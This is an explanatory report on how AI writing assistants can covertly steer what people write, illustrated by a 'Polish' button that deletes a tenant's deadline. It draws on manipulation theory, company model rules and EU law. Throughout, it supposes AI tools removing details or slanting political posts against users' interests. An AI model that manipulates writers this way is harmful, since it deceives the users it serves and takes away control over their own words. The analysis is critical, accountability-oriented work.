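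The researchers compared every response with the AI text for that task. Responses by people who had never seen the text showed how much similarity to expect by chance. On a scale from 0 to 1, seeing the complete answer raised the overlap in vocabulary from 0.104 to 0.128 and the match in sentiment from 0.070 to 0.147. The outline significantly increased only the match in sentiment. Outlines may leave writers freer, but the creative task may also have encouraged more varied answers. Neither kind of help clearly saved time.

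Of the 37 people who said they had used the AI text, 22 said it gave them direction and only ten mentioned its wording. Welzel and Vincent therefore built an editor with bars that show writers, as they type, how closely their draft resembles AI text they have pasted into a side panel. They tried it with four students, who each wrote three paragraphs on a topic of their choice.

The students noticed that the bars rose when they copied or paraphrased. One tried to lower them, while another concluded from the display that they could rely on the AI more. The trial had no comparison group and didn't test whether the finished texts were more independent, so it supports only the claim that such a display can make people more aware of what they borrow.

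Even an accurate display could mislead someone who treats a low score as proof of independence. If the tenant changed "at your earliest convenience" to "whenever suits you", the overlap in vocabulary would fall, but her letter still wouldn't have a deadline.

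## When is steering a writer wrong, and what rules apply?

People who defend writing assistants sometimes conclude that nobody can blame a company for influencing writers, because every product has to behave in some way. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the best-known argument that some choice architecture is unavoidable. They imagine a director of school cafeterias who finds that how she displays the food affects what children choose. She has to put the food somewhere, so she will influence what they eat whatever she does. She could arrange it to make the children best off, arrange it at random, try to match what they would choose on their own, maximise profits, or favour suppliers who offer her bribes.

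Thaler and Sunstein recommend making people better off by their own standards while leaving them free to choose something else. A cafeteria director who takes bribes also has to put the food somewhere, so the need for some arrangement can't justify any particular one.

### Choosing a default for the "Polish" button

Unlike a cafeteria, which has to display its food somehow, an email program doesn't have to finish anyone's sentences, so a company that turns on inline suggestions is choosing to influence writers. Once the company offers a "Polish" button, however, it has to produce some rewrite when people press it. It must then either decide how the rewrite treats details such as a deadline in a tenant's message, or leave that to the training data.

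The default that most people would choose can do more harm than the alternative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 tenants press the button on letters containing a deadline, and that 600 of them would prefer a letter without one. If the button removes deadlines, 400 tenants lose a line they wanted, and if half of them don't notice, 200 send the wrong letter. If the button keeps deadlines, 600 tenants have a line they would rather drop, but they typed it themselves, so perhaps only one in ten overlooks it, and 60 send the wrong letter. Removing deadlines leads to more wrong letters because people overlook a missing sentence more easily than one they wrote. A wrongly dropped deadline may also leave a tenant without heating for another month, while an unwanted one may only annoy the landlord.

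The button could instead prompt each tenant to choose whether to keep the deadline. That would be reasonable for an occasional complaint, but ten such prompts in one email would be tiresome.

Thaler and Sunstein also propose a publicity principle, taken from the philosopher John Rawls. A government should not adopt a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend in public. Applied to companies, the test would rule out removing tenants' deadlines to please landlords who buy the company's other software. It would rule out little else, since a company might happily advertise that its assistant makes every complaint gentler, and nobody can apply the test to a tilt they haven't discovered.

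The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch raised a different objection in *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010). They argued that shaping a person's choice by exploiting flaws in how she decides gives her less control over her own deliberation, even if the choice is good for her. On this view, whether a default is justified depends on both its result and how it influences the writer. Theories of manipulation deal with the second question.

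### Hidden influence and careless influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum set out one such theory in *Online Manipulation* (2019). They define manipulation as influencing someone's decision intentionally and covertly, usually by exploiting a weakness in how she decides. Persuasion, by contrast, offers her reasons openly, and coercion leaves her no acceptable alternative. A manipulated person still seems to be choosing freely, but she can't take the influence into account because she doesn't know about it.

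The experiments on opinionated assistants raise a difficulty for this theory. Warning participants that the assistant was biased did not reduce the shift in their attitudes. Yet if disclosure makes an influence open, the theory implies that the warned participants were not manipulated. Susser and his co-authors could reply that a general warning leaves a lot hidden, because participants who knew that the assistant was biased may still not have recognised its effect on them as they read a particular sentence.

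Michael Klenk, another philosopher, argues in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2021) that manipulation need not be hidden. People can see through a guilt trip and still give in to it. In Klenk's account, a manipulator wants someone to do something and doesn't care whether their method will show that person any reasons they have for doing it.

Klenk's account fits some ordinary product decisions uncomfortably well. If a team keeps whichever design gets people to accept more suggestions, without asking whether the accepted text serves the writer, it is pursuing a goal with indifference to her reasons. That is true even if everything about the design is public. A critic may object that the account covers too much, since a shop owner who plays slow music to keep customers browsing is just as indifferent to their reasons. A defender can agree that this is manipulation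 but reply that some manipulation is too trivial to matter.

### Three explanations for one missing deadline

Imagine three companies whose "Polish" buttons produce exactly the same letter, without the tenant's deadline:

- **An unintended tilt:** the model learned from its training text to write mild letters, and nobody at the company has noticed.
- **A known tilt left in place:** an internal test found that the button removes four deadlines in ten, but the company kept it because users accept the milder versions more often.
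- **A chosen tilt:** the company instructed the model to remove deadlines because it also sells software to landlords.

The tilt the company chose is manipulation under both theories. The company uses the word "Polish" to hide its purpose, relies on the tenant's trust in that word, and doesn't care whether she has any reason to drop the deadline.

The unintended tilt is not manipulation in Susser and his co-authors' sense, which requires intent. Klenk's account doesn't apply to the dropped deadlines either, because nobody wanted tenants to drop them. It could still apply to how the company gets people to accept rewrites in general.

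The theories differ most over the known tilt, where the company has learned of a hidden influence that it didn't create on purpose but benefits from. Whether that counts as intentional depends on why the company keeps the button. It comes close to exploiting tenants' inattention if it keeps the button because they don't notice the missing deadline, but not if every fix it tried made other letters worse and it keeps the button for that reason. For Klenk, the company's reliance on acceptance rates is already enough, because it knows that those rates don't show whether tenants wanted the change.

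An influence can also be wrong without being manipulative. The company that knows about its tool's tilt may be negligent, like a carmaker that finds a fault and tells nobody. Even the unintended tilt may be unfair to tenants as a group. Its makers are at fault only if they should have looked for it, and they have more reason to look as more people use the tool.

### Who is responsible for the letter?

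In all three cases, the tenant sends the letter under her own name and could have read it first, so her landlord is entitled to take it as hers. If the letter contains no deadline, he can fairly say that nobody gave him one, and he can't know what she typed before pressing the button. If the assistant had added a false claim, such as that she called him on a day when she didn't, she would owe him a correction.

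But her responsibility to the landlord doesn't settle what the company owes her. If the tilt was unintended, she and the company could both have caught it. She could have compared the two versions, and the company could have tested the button on complaints before releasing it. If the company knew about the tilt, it had information that she lacked, and a small notice that AI can make mistakes would not give her that information. If the company chose the tilt, it is mainly responsible for the omission, and she was at most careless.

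Each tenant can check her own letter, but only the company, or a researcher who tests the product, can find out that it removes deadlines from tenants' letters more often than it softens landlords' replies. So it makes sense to hold writers responsible for individual texts and companies for patterns across many texts.

Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp and colleagues argued in 2023 that someone who uses a language model can deserve full blame for a harmful text but less than full credit for a good one. If so, writers bear much of the risk of using an assistant, so they have a strong claim to be told how it changes their work.

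### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a long document about how their models should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its document, the Model Spec, around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

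Faithfulness comes first, meaning that the model should work out what people want instead of following their words to the letter, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. This could help a tenant writing a complaint to her landlord, because a model that understands what the complaint is for should keep her deadline. But the model might also decide that she "really" wants a good relationship with her landlord, and remove the deadline for her sake.

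The Spec addresses that danger with a similar example, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. A user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user reflect, but it must not act as if its own guess about the user's later wishes were "a decision the user has already made". By this standard, a good assistant would fix the tenant's grammar, leave the deadline in, and perhaps mention that it sounds stern. This is easy to do in a chat, but a six-word inline suggestion leaves no room for that conversation.

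The Spec tells the model to approach questions objectively by default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one just because it thinks they would like to hear it, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). So the model should write a balanced post for the resident who asks for "a post about cycle lanes", and an argument against them for her neighbour who asks for one.

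*Claude's constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, says Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally and respect people's right to make decisions that are theirs to make. On contested political questions, Claude should by default offer balanced information, use neutral rather than loaded terms, and generally not volunteer its opinions. The constitution also forbids influencing people in ways that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency. It adds a test much like the publicity principle: if Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

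That test is useful against deliberate influence, but a model can't disclose a habit it hasn't detected. The models that made posts more favourable to feminism had instructions to preserve the user's meaning, and may have had no indication that they were failing. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Anthropic promises to be open about how Claude's behaviour departs from what the company intends. The documents are therefore good evidence of the companies' aims, but tests such as IssueBench are better evidence of what the models write.

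### Assistants built by other companies

Many people use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through other companies' products. Suppose a property company adds a writing assistant built on an OpenAI model to the website where tenants report repairs. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules take priority over the property company's instructions, which take priority over the tenant's. If the company tells the model to keep all messages short and polite, the model should normally comply.

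The previous version of the Spec, by OpenAI (2025), prohibited anyone from using its models for manipulation or for "undermining human autonomy" in any deployment. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 revision kept these limits. But the 2025 version applied other commitments, including openness about the important rules behind a model's behaviour, only to OpenAI's own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. It encouraged outside developers to follow them but didn't require it. OpenAI explained that it gives developers broad latitude because it trusts that those who restrict users too much will be less competitive. Competition does little to protect a tenant, however, because a tenant can't choose a different landlord's website.

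OpenAI limits how developers can use its models to steer users. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, said that models should avoid steering users with an agenda. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, developers who present an assistant as neutral while secretly using it to push an agenda can lose their access to OpenAI's models. If the property company told the model to remove deadlines and labelled the button "Polish", it could lose its access, though OpenAI would have to find out first.

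Anthropic's constitution is more explicit about this kind of conflict. Under it, companies that build on Claude can restrict and adjust what it does but should not turn it against its users, and Claude should refuse to manipulate users against their interests even if a company instructs it to. However, the constitution applies only to Anthropic's "mainline, general-access Claude models", and Anthropic has some specialised models that don't fully fit it.

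Rules for a model also can't control what a developer does with its output. OpenAI acknowledges that a model used through its programming interface can't detect whether there is a separate end user, or how its text relates to what that person sees. Even if the model followed every rule, the property company could request four endings for the tenant's letter, discard the three with deadlines and show the tenant only the mild one.

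Neither document applies to Google's Gemini, which powers Gmail's writing tools. Microsoft published a code of conduct in September 2026 that would guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) describes the code as a draft for the company's in-house AI, so it might not cover a Copilot feature that runs on another company's model.

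Outsiders can rarely check the instructions a product adds. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, notes that system prompts can change quickly and that Anthropic publishes its own while other labs keep theirs private. One exception was X, which published the template for "Explain this post".

### The European ban on manipulative AI

Company promises are voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act is not. Article 5 of the Act bans some AI systems outright, including manipulative ones. The ban has applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A regulator would have to establish four things:

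1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People therefore make decisions they would not otherwise have made.
4. Those decisions cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to.

The chosen tilt might meet all four conditions. The label "Polish" is deceptive if it hides an instruction to help landlords. The tenant sends a letter she would not otherwise have sent, and a winter month without heating could damage her health. If the same company secretly made posts about cycle lanes slightly more positive, the ban probably wouldn't apply, because significant harm would be hard to show.

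The word "purposefully" is the main obstacle to applying the ban to the unintended tilt, but it may not be decisive. The Act covers effects as well as aims, and under its preamble a company need not have intended to cause significant harm, which can accumulate over time. In its February 2025 guidelines on the ban, the European Commission recognises that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training. Still, it seems a stretch to call a habit of writing mild letters a manipulative technique. The known tilt is more open to challenge, since a company that has read its own test results can't claim it was unaware of the effect.

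### Labels for AI text and duties for platforms

The AI Act's transparency rules, in Article 50, began to apply in August 2026. Providers must mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect, with a transitional period for systems already on the market. Tools are exempt if they perform an "assistive function for standard editing" or do not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. Models have changed the meaning of essays they were asked only to correct, so the exception may be narrower in practice than it looks, and a "Polish" button might not qualify.

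A separate rule requires organisations to disclose when they use AI to write text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A council that publishes a slanted summary therefore needs no label if an official has approved it. This exemption relies heavily on the official's attention, and the participants in Röttger and colleagues' experiment seldom edited what the AI wrote for them. A label would not reveal the slant anyway, because it shows only that AI helped to write the text.

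Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) prohibits online platforms from designing their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. Unlike the AI Act's ban, it does not require significant harm, so a violation is easier to establish. It also does not mention intent. The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", including negative effects on elections, civic discourse and freedom of expression.

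The DSA's main weakness here is that it defines a platform as a service that spreads users' information to the public, which leaves out private email.

| Rule | Assistant in private email | Assistant for posts on a very large platform |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: ban on manipulation | Covered | Covered |
| AI Act: marking of AI text | Covered, except for standard editing | Covered, except for standard editing |
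| DSA: ban on deceptive design | Not covered | Covered |
| DSA: systemic risks | Not covered | Covered |

Regulators are pursuing Microsoft over its Copilot plans under ordinary consumer law. That law could also apply to a company that hid that a sponsor had paid for a suggestion.

### Do subtle tilts escape these laws?

Tsirtsis and colleagues, including the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, think AI writing assistants shape what people write and choose. They argue that it is "problematic" but legal for a platform's assistant to slant users' posts. In the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation*, Wachter calls this a form of influence that the law "has yet to catch up with".

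Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document how they tested them, but Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that it is unclear whether developers have to test for bias in edited text or disclose any they find. Developers of the most powerful models, trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, must also assess systemic risks. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that a biased edit is serious enough to count as a systemic risk, since the Act's examples include illegal, false or discriminatory content, and a post edited to be slightly more favourable to gun control is none of these.

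The Act also classes systems as high-risk if their makers intend them to influence elections or voting. High-risk systems would face strict duties, which a later amendment has postponed until December 2027. But a tool for improving posts has no such intended purpose, even if it affects votes. Under the DSA, somebody would need to show that the tilts harm civic discourse or free expression. The researchers accept that their work doesn't prove this, because they only simulated the shift in public opinion.

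This account is persuasive for small, unintended tilts. It is weaker for tilts that a company chose or knowingly kept, because it does not discuss the two rules that fit such cases best, the AI Act's ban on manipulation and the DSA's ban on deceptive design. A platform that offered to "improve" posts while secretly instructing the model to favour one side would be impairing its users' ability to decide what to say, and Article 25 of the DSA might well cover that. The platform could answer that the article concerns the design of buttons and menus, not the wording of a suggestion. The question seems open, as there appears to be no decision yet on a slanted suggestion under either law.

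The paper's view of systemic risk is also open to challenge. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed, names "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks that signatories must assess. It describes this as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, and mentions influence that people can't reasonably detect. Covert influence on a large population would be hard to exclude from that description. But the word "strategic" suggests a plan, so the code offers little protection from unintended bias.

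Tsirtsis and colleagues also doubt that the EU will enforce its rules, given the resistance of large technology companies and the political climate. They report that every platform has abandoned a voluntary commitment to fund an independent body that would help researchers get data. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, so their description of it as not yet in force is out of date. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from those models' developers, evaluate the models and fine the developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

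The Commission has also begun to enforce the DSA. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million, partly because the platform's blue "verified" badge misled users about whose identity X had checked. That was a deceptive-design case under Article 25, though the badge was visible and X had changed its meaning openly. A month later, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of building Grok into the platform. Sexualised images, not political slant, prompted that investigation, but it shows that the Commission considers a platform's built-in AI subject to the DSA.

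A regulator pursuing a slanted assistant would still need evidence, and one user's text would not be enough. The DSA gives approved researchers a legal right to data from very large platforms, whether or not those platforms keep their voluntary commitments. That right does not cover an assistant inside private email, where the tenant wrote to her landlord.
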